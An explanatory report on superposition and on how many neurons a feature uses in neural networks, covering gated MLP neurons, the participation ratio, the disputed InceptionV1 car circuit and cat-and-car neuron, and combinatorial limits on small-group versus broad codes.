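# How many neurons does a feature use? Superposition across small groups of neurons and across hundreds

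## What is a feature, and how do you count the neurons it uses?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A network's most basic unit is the neuron, a single number that the network computes anew for each piece of its input. Large networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some concepts must share neurons. Researchers call this superposition. If each neuron stood for one recognisable concept instead, a person could read the network neuron by neuron. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons a single concept uses.

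Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, distinguishes Arabic text from everything else. A single neuron might be active only on Arabic. In a small-group code, a few neurons, say three, would each respond to Arabic and other things, and only their combined activity would identify Arabic. In a broad code, three hundred neurons would each change their activity slightly when the text is Arabic, and none would matter much alone.

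The difference affects how researchers look for a feature. If only one neuron or three represent Arabic, they can check those neurons directly to see whether the model has detected it. If the feature is spread faintly across three hundred, they usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite the neurons' activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rewriting is never exact, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give that as one reason to prefer the neurons themselves. Interpretability researchers listed the question of how many neurons a feature uses as an open problem before sparse autoencoders came into wide use. They proposed taking one feature of a one-layer language model, finding every neuron that represents it, and seeing whether the set is small or diffuse.

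### What an MLP neuron computes

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it, so the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, and their hidden units are the neurons this report is about.

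In older transformers, the layer computes a neuron's activation by first taking the dot product of the residual stream, x, with the neuron's input vector, which measures how far x points in that vector's direction. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. The layer multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Because a ReLU activation is never negative, the neuron can't subtract its output vector from the stream.

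Newer models mostly have gated neurons, with two input vectors instead of one. All twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* are of this kind. They come from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, and all except the Gemma models use a function named SwiGLU:

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

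The layer takes the dot product of x with the gate vector and passes it through SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. It then takes the dot product of x with the up vector (which Gerstner and Schütze call the "linear input" vector) and leaves that number as it is. The activation is the product of these two numbers, and it scales the output vector as before.

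Nothing keeps the up factor above zero, so a wide-open gate and a negative up factor give a strongly negative activation, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. SiLU has a quirk of its own as well. For moderately negative inputs it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest, and this allows small activations of either sign when the gate is nearly shut. Some worked values:

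| gate · x | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

Which sign of a neuron's activation counts as positive is partly a matter of labelling. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. Some researchers therefore treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as two separate units, called neuron poles.

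A neuron's small activations can matter. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, describes a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B. Its output vector lies close to the direction for the word "again", while its gate and up vectors both point roughly the opposite way. On a sample of 20 million tokens, the gate was positive and the up factor negative 67.7% of the time, although the similarity of the two vectors would lead one to expect factors that mostly agree in sign and so give a positive activation. The activations obviously connected with "again" occurred when both factors were negative, which was about 17% of the sample. They often fell on tokens such as "once", where "again" is a likely continuation. None of them exceeded 1.58, whereas the neuron's activations overall ran from −5.12 to 3.48. A list of only the largest positive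 and negative activations would therefore have missed the neuron's clearest role, and a count based on that list would have left it out of the neurons that help to predict "again".

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in Arabic, that a noun is plural, or that a patch of an image contains a curve. No definition satisfies the whole field. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and tentatively used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a neuron of its own. A later essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, treats that definition as a sign of a stronger belief, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything a model computes. The definition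 also partly answers the question of how many neurons a feature uses, since it makes one neuron per feature the ideal, from which real networks depart only because they have too few neurons.

Counting neurons does not require that assumption. It requires only what Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation, in which each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present at strengths s₁, s₂, …, then the layer's activations are

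h = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

where each w is a vector with one entry per neuron. The entry gives the amount by which that neuron's activation changes when the feature appears at strength 1. The feature itself may be a very complicated function of the text; only the step from feature to activations has to be linear. "How many neurons does Arabic use?" then becomes a question about a single vector: how many of its entries are large?

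Superposition means that the network represents more features than the space has dimensions. In a layer of n neurons, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is present, the other appears faintly present too.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Every neuron in this small-group code has two meanings, but it is not yet superposition, because three features on three neurons leave nothing ambiguous. The strength of cat, for example, is half of neuron 1's activation plus neuron 2's minus neuron 3's, whatever other features are present.

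Adding a fourth neuron makes six pairs, so six features can each have their own pair, but no linear formula can recover six independent strengths from four numbers. Suppose we read each feature by averaging its two neurons. When the feature on neurons 1 and 2 appears at strength 1, its own average is 1. The four pairs that share a neuron with it average 0.5, which is interference, and the remaining pair averages 0. A threshold of 0.75 removes the false readings. But if the feature on neurons 3 and 4 appears at the same time, all four neurons are at 1 and all six features seem to be present. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Under that condition, there can be far more features than neurons, since 10,000 neurons form nearly 50 million pairs.

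A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Each neuron in the four-neuron code is polysemantic, with three meanings. Real examples are easy to find, and Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, mentions image models with neurons that respond to poetry and to dice. Chan wrote the essay to argue against using "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, as many researchers had come to do. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. The hypothesis is that features are directions and that there are more features than dimensions. Chan also quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, for the point that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition.

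The simplest counterexample has features at right angles to one another that do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere, because the sum of the two activations depends only on the first feature and the difference depends only on the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one feature per axis.

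Chan also gives a case where such mixing is useful. A small ReLU network can learn to multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, approximating each square with a few line segments. Its neurons respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that fire when either is large and might call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan grants that it is fair to say that x + y and x − y are the true features here and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

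Besides computations that call for mixed neurons, Chan suggests two other ways a network with enough neurons might still learn features that don't align with single neurons. Training may stop at a good enough solution that happens to mix features, particularly if they rarely occur together, since the errors from mixing then add little to the loss. Or two properties may be so strongly correlated in the training data that one neuron representing a blend of them works well. Other possibilities abandon the linear picture altogether, such as features that are not directions, or memorisation that works like a lookup table. These are all arguments about what could happen, and Chan had not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Chan expected superposition to account for a good part of the polysemanticity that people see.

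Whether a network has more features than neurons is a separate question from how many neurons each feature uses, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the other. If a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 features at right angles to each other, rotated at random relative to the neuron axes, then every feature is spread across the whole layer but there is no superposition. In the code that gives each pair of neurons its own feature, superposition is extreme even though each feature uses only two neurons.

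The count also depends on what one takes the feature to be. A note by the AI company Anthropic divides the old idea of a "distributed representation" into composition and superposition, and illustrates them with coloured shapes. If a network has one neuron for green and another for circles, a green circle activates both. The same activations can be described as one feature, "green circle", that uses two neurons, or as two features, green and circle, that use one neuron each.

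### Why the coordinates matter

All of these counts assume that a neuron is a special direction in its space, but some vectors inside a transformer lie in spaces with no special directions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. If you multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that come next by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate of the embedding now means something else. The original coordinates were therefore not special, and it is pointless to ask what the 57th one represents.

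This trick does not work on the activations of an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The architecture therefore singles out one set of axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

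The nonlinearity doesn't single out any axes in the residual stream or in the MLP output, which is the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The MLP output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An output vector generally has non-zero entries everywhere, so even a feature that uses exactly one neuron appears in the MLP output as a pattern over thousands of coordinates. Counting the large entries there would make that feature seem to use many neurons. This mistake is easy to make because the activations and the output both belong to "the MLP". Arora and colleagues found that the sets of units that account for a behaviour were about a hundred times smaller on MLP activations than on MLP outputs, which earlier work had used as its baseline.

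In trained models, the residual stream's coordinates are not quite interchangeable. In work summarised on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers investigated signs that some coordinates behave differently from others. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. But the difference is a by-product of training, and the favoured coordinates are still not neurons.

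### Four counts that are easy to confuse

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, carry the feature "Arabic text". Neuron A alone predicts Arabic almost perfectly, so detecting the feature takes one neuron. Switching A off doesn't change what the model writes, because B and C supply the same information, so changing the model's behaviour requires switching off all three. A given Arabic token strongly activates 900 neurons, because it is also a noun, in a news report, near the end of a sentence. Neuron A also responds to Hebrew and to file names, so it responds to three features in total. All four counts (1, 3, 900 and 3) describe the same arrangement, and any of them could appear in a headline about "how many neurons".

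Researchers measure detection with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only k neurons. They raise k until the classifier does about as well as one that uses the whole layer, and for some features a handful of neurons is enough. This gives the smallest number of neurons that suffices, which can be far below the number that carry the feature. If fifty neurons held identical copies of a feature, the probe would need only one. A probe can also succeed by relying on information that the model never uses, or on something that merely accompanies the feature in the test data, such as a style of punctuation.

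To find out which neurons affect a model's behaviour, researchers use ablation. They set a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and see how the output changes. Arora and colleagues tested sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. That figure counts the same neuron on two different tokens as two units. It also covers the whole computation, including identifying the subject and whether it is singular, so it is not the number of neurons that represent "plural".

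The number of neurons active on one token is a different quantity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. So on any one pass, the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of the neuron activations. But the remaining 7.8% represent all the features present at that moment, so we can't use the percentage to estimate how many neurons one feature uses without knowing roughly how many features are present.

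The last count is of features per neuron. Tigges and colleagues grouped the roles that each neuron plays in the model's computations into what they call modes, and found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that far outweighs the rest. Their co-author Nick Cammarata had earlier estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses this estimate in his commentary *I Can See Everything*. A thousand neurons could all have the same single job, so these findings don't show that each feature uses only one neuron.

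If a layer has N neurons and represents F features, each using k neurons on average, then each neuron helps represent F × k / N features on average. With 10,000 neurons and 100,000 features, each neuron helps represent 30 features if each feature uses three neurons, and 3,000 if each uses three hundred. If every neuron helped represent only one feature, F × k would have to equal 10,000, so the layer could represent 10,000 features using one neuron each, about 3,300 using three, or only 33 using three hundred. It is therefore hard to reconcile neurons that each have one job with a great many features that each use hundreds of neurons. But a neuron with one "main job" may also contribute faintly to thousands of other features, which we would miss if we counted only main jobs.

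### Putting a number on spread

Once a feature is a vector w with one entry per neuron, one still has to decide which entries are large. Any cut-off is arbitrary. A common way round this is the participation ratio, which needs none:

participation ratio = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴

The sums run over all the neurons. If k neurons have equal weight and the rest have zero, the ratio is k. If the k weights are unequal, the ratio is less than k, because the fourth power in the denominator emphasises the largest weights.

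Suppose a feature has half of its squared weight spread evenly over 3 neurons and the other half spread evenly over 300 more. If the vector is scaled so that Σw² = 1, each of the 3 neurons has w² = 1/6 and each of the 300 has w² = 1/600. The sum of fourth powers is 3/36 + 300/360,000, or about 0.0842, so the ratio is 1/0.0842, or about 12.

This feature has a core of 3 neurons and a long tail of 300, with no distinct group of 12. The participation ratio barely depends on the number of neurons in the tail. With 3,000 instead of 300, it would rise from 11.9 to 12.0. A better description comes from keeping only the largest entries and measuring the cosine between the shortened vector and the original, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine equals the square root of the share of squared weight kept, so the 3 core neurons, which hold half the squared weight, give √0.5, or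 0.71. The table compares this feature with one that has 12 equal weights and almost the same participation ratio.

| Neurons kept, largest first | Cosine with 12 equal weights | Cosine with 3 large and 300 small weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 245 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 303 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether 0.71 is good enough depends on the purpose. If every neuron carried the same amount of independent noise, the cosine would also be the fraction of the signal-to-noise ratio kept by reading only the core, in this case 71%. That may be more than enough for detecting Arabic. Erasing Arabic from the layer is harder, because the tail alone also has a cosine of 0.71 with the full feature, and a later layer could in principle read Arabic from the tail.

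A participation ratio also needs a baseline. A random direction has a ratio of about a third of the number of coordinates, or roughly 1,370 in a space of 4,096. We would therefore expect a ratio of about that size in the residual stream if its axes had no meaning.

On MLP activations, a less obvious problem is that the participation ratio depends on how gated neurons are scaled. Dividing the up vectors of the 3 core neurons by ten and multiplying their output vectors by ten leaves every contribution to the residual stream unchanged, so the model behaves identically. But the core neurons' activations shrink to a tenth of their former size, which brings their entries in w down to match the other 300 and raises the participation ratio from 12 to 303. Multiplying each entry of w by the length of that neuron's output vector before taking the ratio fixes this, because the two changes then cancel.

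## Was the first reported case of a feature spread over several neurons real?

The idea that networks spread features over several neurons comes from work on InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014, also called GoogLeNet. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. About a hundred of those categories are dog breeds. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies each of its detectors at every position in the image. Researchers call each detector a neuron. A neuron computes its activation from the activations in the previous layer, much as a ReLU neuron in an MLP layer does. The main layers, in order, are 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b.

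### The car circuit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain parts of this network by reading the weights between neurons. One example begins with a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars. Its incoming weights show that it is excited by windows near the top of the patch of image it covers and by wheels near the bottom. The neuron seemed to respond only to cars, so the "car" feature used one neuron in this layer.

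The researchers expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, 4d, or at least would not have been surprised to find one. Instead, the car neuron fed into several neurons that mainly detected dogs, so a photograph of a car would raise the activity of those dog detectors.

This was striking because the network had a clean car neuron in layer 4c and mixed cars with dogs afterwards. If it had never separated the two, one could suppose that detecting them was somehow entangled and that mixed neurons were hard to avoid. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, and they called it superposition.

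The original explanation was that spreading the car feature over dog detectors saves neurons. The network needs many neurons for dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, the dog detectors can also carry information about cars, and a later layer can distinguish the two from the pattern of activity. "Car" then needs no neuron of its own in layer 4d. The code that gives each pair of neurons its own feature saves neurons in the same way.

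If they were right, the car feature was spread over a small group of neurons. Their method would probably have missed a feature spread over hundreds, because they mostly studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features and set aside a long tail of weaker connections even for the neurons they understood best. If the car neuron also had weak connections to hundreds of neurons in 4d, those connections would have been in that tail.

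Chan reproduced the picture of the circuit four years later, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, when describing the evidence for polysemantic neurons. But Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, has since written that it was the only example they showed and the only one he ever saw.

### A stored feature needs a reader

Storing something is useful only if you can get it back. Suppose four neurons in layer 4d respond as follows, and a neuron in the next layer has the weights in the last column.

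| Neuron in 4d | Terrier | Hound | Car | Weight into the later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A car gives the later neuron an input of 1 + 1 = 2, while a terrier or a hound gives it 1 − 1 = 0. We can call this neuron a reader, because it recovers "car" from four dog detectors. The car neuron in 4c is the writer, because it put the pattern there.

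Now suppose that no later neuron has weights like these. Neuron 1 responds to terriers and cars because it detects anything that faces left, neuron 3 detects glossy dark surfaces, and different later neurons use each of these signals. The car still produces the same pattern across the four neurons, and a researcher could train a linear classifier to detect cars from it. But the network never uses the pattern to identify cars, so it has not stored "car" there in any useful sense.

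In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata says he now thinks the famous circuit was like this. He and Olah had expected later neurons to read the car back out, but he writes that "nothing reads that combination". He thinks the connections from the car neuron to the dog detectors were ordinary generalisation and composition, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right shape.

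Another of his findings suggests why a car neuron might excite dog detectors. *I Can See Everything* quotes his report of more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose, responding to cars, dogs and other objects in that pose. If the "dog detectors" in 4d are of this kind, a car activates several of them just as a green circle activates one neuron for green and one for circles.

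The original evidence was incomplete by *Zoom In*'s own standard. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in layer 3b detect curves, one of which was that those neurons feed into neurons that should need curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals. For the car feature, they described how it is written into several neurons but didn't identify any later neurons that use it. Their sentence about retrieval refers to recovering the dog feature, not the car feature. A later dog neuron would have to recover the dog feature anyway to avoid mistaking cars for dogs, and it could do so even if nothing recovered the car feature.

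Still, the claim that nothing reads the pattern covers every later neuron, so one neuron that clearly reads it would refute the claim. One could look for such a neuron by comparing the car neuron's outgoing weights with the incoming weights of each neuron in 4e, but this might miss a case in which several neurons each read part of the pattern. A better test would be to subtract the car neuron's contribution from the dog detectors, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network gets worse at naming cars. Olah and colleagues held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of such an edit, and here the two interpretations predict different effects.

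The connections that Olah and colleagues found are undisputed, but whether they show a feature spread over several neurons depends on which neurons we count. If we count every neuron whose activity changes when the feature is present, "car" was spread over several neurons in 4d, but nobody has shown this if we count only the neurons from which the network recovers the feature.

### The neuron for cats and cars

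*Zoom In* also made neuron 55 in layer 4e famous. It responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that activated the neuron as much as possible, and saw in them the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They wrote that the neuron was detecting these things and "not some subtle shared feature".

Cammarata now thinks there is a shared feature, a V shape, and that it isn't very subtle. He recognized it almost at once when he looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what they might have in common. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the neuron, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already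 Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Round shapes inhibit the neuron.

Cammarata first wrote that this was a V-shape neuron, not a cat and car neuron. He revised the essay on 30 October, and Head Topics gives the new position that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim, because a pure V detector should respond to any V, including a folded newspaper or a drawing of two lines. A neuron that detects V-shaped cats and V-shaped cars may ignore the newspaper. In that case, the V shape would explain why cats and cars share a neuron but would not fully describe what the neuron does.

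The weaker claim still counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things simply because they rarely occur together. It is also less new than it seems, because the layer-by-layer notes to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on the same network, already described the concepts that share a neuron in layer 4e as usually "still visually similar". Their examples are satellite dishes paired with sombreros, and turtle shells paired with fretted instruments.

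"V shape" is a broad description, though, and a great many photographs contain a V. The description is informative only if it rules some images out. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the neuron as a detector of pointy objects and mentions two things that don't excite it: a snail's shell and the face of a dobermann. The shell is round, so it fits the description that the neuron doesn't respond. But a dobermann has a long, tapering head and often pointed ears, and someone who knew only the words "pointy objects" might well have predicted a response. If we decide which things are pointy after seeing which ones excite the neuron, no image could show that the description is wrong.

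Researchers have already tested this network's curve neurons more strictly. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, examined images that activated these neurons weakly as well as strongly, to see whether the neurons had a second function. Edges and angles caused the weak responses, as one would expect from the way the network detects curves. *Zoom In* also reports responses to artificial curves and to photographs rotated step by step. A similar test of neuron 55 would include drawings of V shapes with no cat or car, cats and cars that show no V, and V shapes at various angles. Ideally, people who had read the neuron's description but had not seen its responses would predict the results.

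Cats' legs would be a useful case to include. They were on the original list, and it is less obvious where the V is.

Cammarata's side also has some merit, because people tend to name what they see in a picture by its object and so may overlook a shape or texture that several objects share. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with biological neurons. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says that labeling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat may be a "trap". Wang and Carlos Ponce let the recorded neurons' responses guide an image generator, so that the test images depend less on what the experimenters expect. Cammarata's remedy is to ask how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns.

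### Retraining InceptionV1

The two famous examples involve a handful of neurons, but nearly all of InceptionV1's deepest layers were hard to interpret, and superposition was a plausible reason. The notes to *Feature Visualization* describe the synthetic images for 5b, the last layer, as mostly "nonsensical collages".

Cammarata tested this by training the network again with a better architecture. He kept the model size and training data the same but added standard improvements, introduced since 2014, that help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original. Since the size and data were unchanged, a shortage of neurons cannot be the whole reason the original layer was so hard to interpret.

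Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated things for lack of space, neurons in the smallest versions should instead have responded to the strangest mixtures.

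He also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They appeared to be "overgrowing locally", coming to respond to things similar to what they already detected. He therefore blames the old architecture and poor tools for looking at neurons, not superposition.

The result is good evidence that individual neurons can be easy to understand, but it doesn't show that each feature has its own neuron. ImageNet has separate categories for taxis and sports cars. A small network with a single neuron for all cars must either confuse the two or use other neurons to tell them apart, for instance one that responds to yellow surfaces. In the second case, the network represents "taxi" with a small group of neurons, even though each of them is easy to understand.

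The last layer is also a favourable place to look for legible neurons. In the original design it has 1,024 neurons, and the classifier that follows chooses among 1,000 categories, so there are enough neurons for one per category. The disputed car circuit is in the middle of the network, where there is no such match between neurons and categories. Cammarata describes the retrained model as broadly legible throughout, but the figure of 99 to 100% is for the last layer only.

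### Who decides whether a neuron is interpretable?

That figure depends on what counts as "easily interpretable". Cammarata has put the retrained model online, so others can look at the neurons themselves, and they may well disagree. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, already thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

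Another approach is to ask people who have no stake in the answer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited online workers to judge 767 neurons from nine image models. For each neuron, the workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With natural photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

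None of the other eight models did better than the original GoogLeNet, and the two newest architectures did slightly worse. This may not contradict Cammarata, even though several of the eight use later designs that help deep networks learn. The workers judged neurons from many layers, whereas his most dramatic improvement was in the last one. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no substantial relation between a neuron's score and its depth, except in two models with far more training data. The test probably doesn't measure what made researchers call GoogLeNet's deep layers nonsensical, since those layers do about as well on it as the others.

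The cat and car neuron could score very well on this test whichever account of it is right, because a worker who has seen cats and cars among the nine strong images will pick the new cat without having to notice any V.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a further problem when they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the neuron did not respond to. When the researchers measured each model against its own baseline, the order of the two models reversed, so small differences between architectures on the original test mean little.

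The same data contain a larger effect that matters more for the V shape. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two of the models with new images, drawn from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top, scores fell sharply. An explanation that people form from the images that activate a neuron most may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of its activity, including much of its fairly strong activity.

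Confidence is not a good guide either. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision transformers, which were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, and to point to where each feature would appear in a new photograph. People were most confident about the features of one model, DINOv2, but they agreed least on what those features were and were worst at locating them. The pointing task would suit neuron 55, because someone who expects a V and someone who expects a cat would often click in different places.

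### Other image models

Colin and colleagues also give a reason not to generalise from InceptionV1. Four of their six models learned without ImageNet's category labels, and all four had features harder to interpret than those of a model of the same size trained on the labels. InceptionV1 also learned from labels, so it belongs to the group with more interpretable features.

Evidence from AlexNet, a 2012 image model that did learn from labels, points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand, which the paper attributes to representations distributed over many neurons. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet's architecture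 is even more dated than InceptionV1's. Retraining AlexNet with modern improvements, at the same size and on the same data, would show whether his explanation holds for a second network.

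## In theory, should a feature use a few neurons or many?

The evidence from image models doesn't settle how many neurons a feature uses, so this section considers what a network would gain or lose by putting each feature on a few neurons instead of hundreds. Counting and elementary probability give part of the answer. The rest comes from toy models and mathematical papers on how a network could compute more features than it has neurons.

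### Is there room for small groups?

A layer of 512 neurons contains 512 × 511 × 510 / 6 = 22,238,720 possible sets of three neurons, so it could assign a different set to each of more than 22 million features. But some of these sets share two of their three neurons, and features on such similar sets would be easy to confuse.

Suppose we allow no two sets to share more than one neuron. A neuron has 511 possible partners, and each set it belongs to uses up two of them, so it can belong to at most 255 sets. Multiplying by 512 neurons and dividing by 3, because each set is counted once for each of its three neurons, gives a limit of 43,520 sets, or 85 features per neuron. This limit can be reached because 513 objects can form triples in which every pair occurs exactly once, as mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. Removing one object and the triples that contain it leaves 43,520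 triples.

The same rule, that two sets can share at most one neuron, allows fewer sets when each set is larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, give a limit of n(n − 1) / (S(S − 1)) sets of S neurons in a layer of n. For 512 neurons, this allows at most 2,907 sets of ten. With 24 neurons per set, the limit is about 474, which is fewer features than neurons. A code that uses many neurons per feature must therefore let features share many of them. This may still work, since two sets of 100 neurons that share 20 each have 80 that the other lacks.

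### How much do the features interfere?

Suppose each feature uses k randomly chosen neurons, with each weight randomly set to +1/√k or −1/√k so that every feature has the same total strength. The overlap of two features, the dot product of their weight vectors, measures how much they interfere.

Each shared neuron contributes +1/k or −1/k to the overlap. Two features share k²/512 neurons on average, so the mean square of the overlap is k²/512 × 1/k² = 1/512. Because k cancels, the root-mean-square overlap is 1/√512, or about 0.044, whether a feature uses three neurons or a hundred.

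Small and large sets of neurons distribute interference differently. Two random triples share a neuron only about 1.75% of the time, but when they do, they usually overlap by a third. Two random sets of 100 share about 20 neurons, whose contributions mostly cancel, leaving a small overlap nearly every time.

Suppose a later neuron takes the dot product of the layer's activations with a feature's weights, and the feature counts as present if the result exceeds 0.5. The table shows what happens to a feature that is absent while 10 or 100 others are present at strength 1.

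| | 3 neurons per feature | 100 neurons per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap of two features | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Chance that two features share a neuron | 1.75% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of a reading of exactly 0, with 10 others present | 84% | 3% |
| Chance of a false alarm, with 10 others present | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Chance of a false alarm, with 100 others present | 11.5% | 13% |

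With 10 other features present, the small-group code usually gives a perfect reading, but it also gives far more false alarms than the broad code. Among 10,000 absent features, about 32 would seem present in the small-group code and about 2 in the broad code. A false alarm on a triple usually requires two collisions with the same sign. In the broad code, the interference must be about 3.6 times its typical size of 0.14 to reach the threshold, which is rarer. With 100 other features present, each code would falsely report more than 1,000 of the absent features.

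Choosing the triples carefully hardly helps. In the arrangement of 43,520 triples, each triple still shares a neuron with 762 others, which is again 1.75% of them. The arrangement only prevents a single feature from causing a false alarm by activating two of another feature's three neurons.

The broad code's advantage depends on the random signs. Activations in a ReLU layer can't be negative, so a feature that switches on neurons from zero has only positive weights. Its overlaps with other features therefore add up instead of cancelling. Two sets of 100 neurons overlap by 0.195 on average, and ten active features raise the reading of an absent one to about 2. Subtracting a constant would help only if the number of active features hardly varied, since three more active features would raise the reading by 0.6. The later neuron could instead subtract the layer's total activity, but it would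 then need weights on all 512 neurons. With triples the average overlap is only 0.006, so this problem barely arises, though false alarms with ten others present rise to 1.3%. Gated neurons can take either sign, so they could in principle keep the cancellation.

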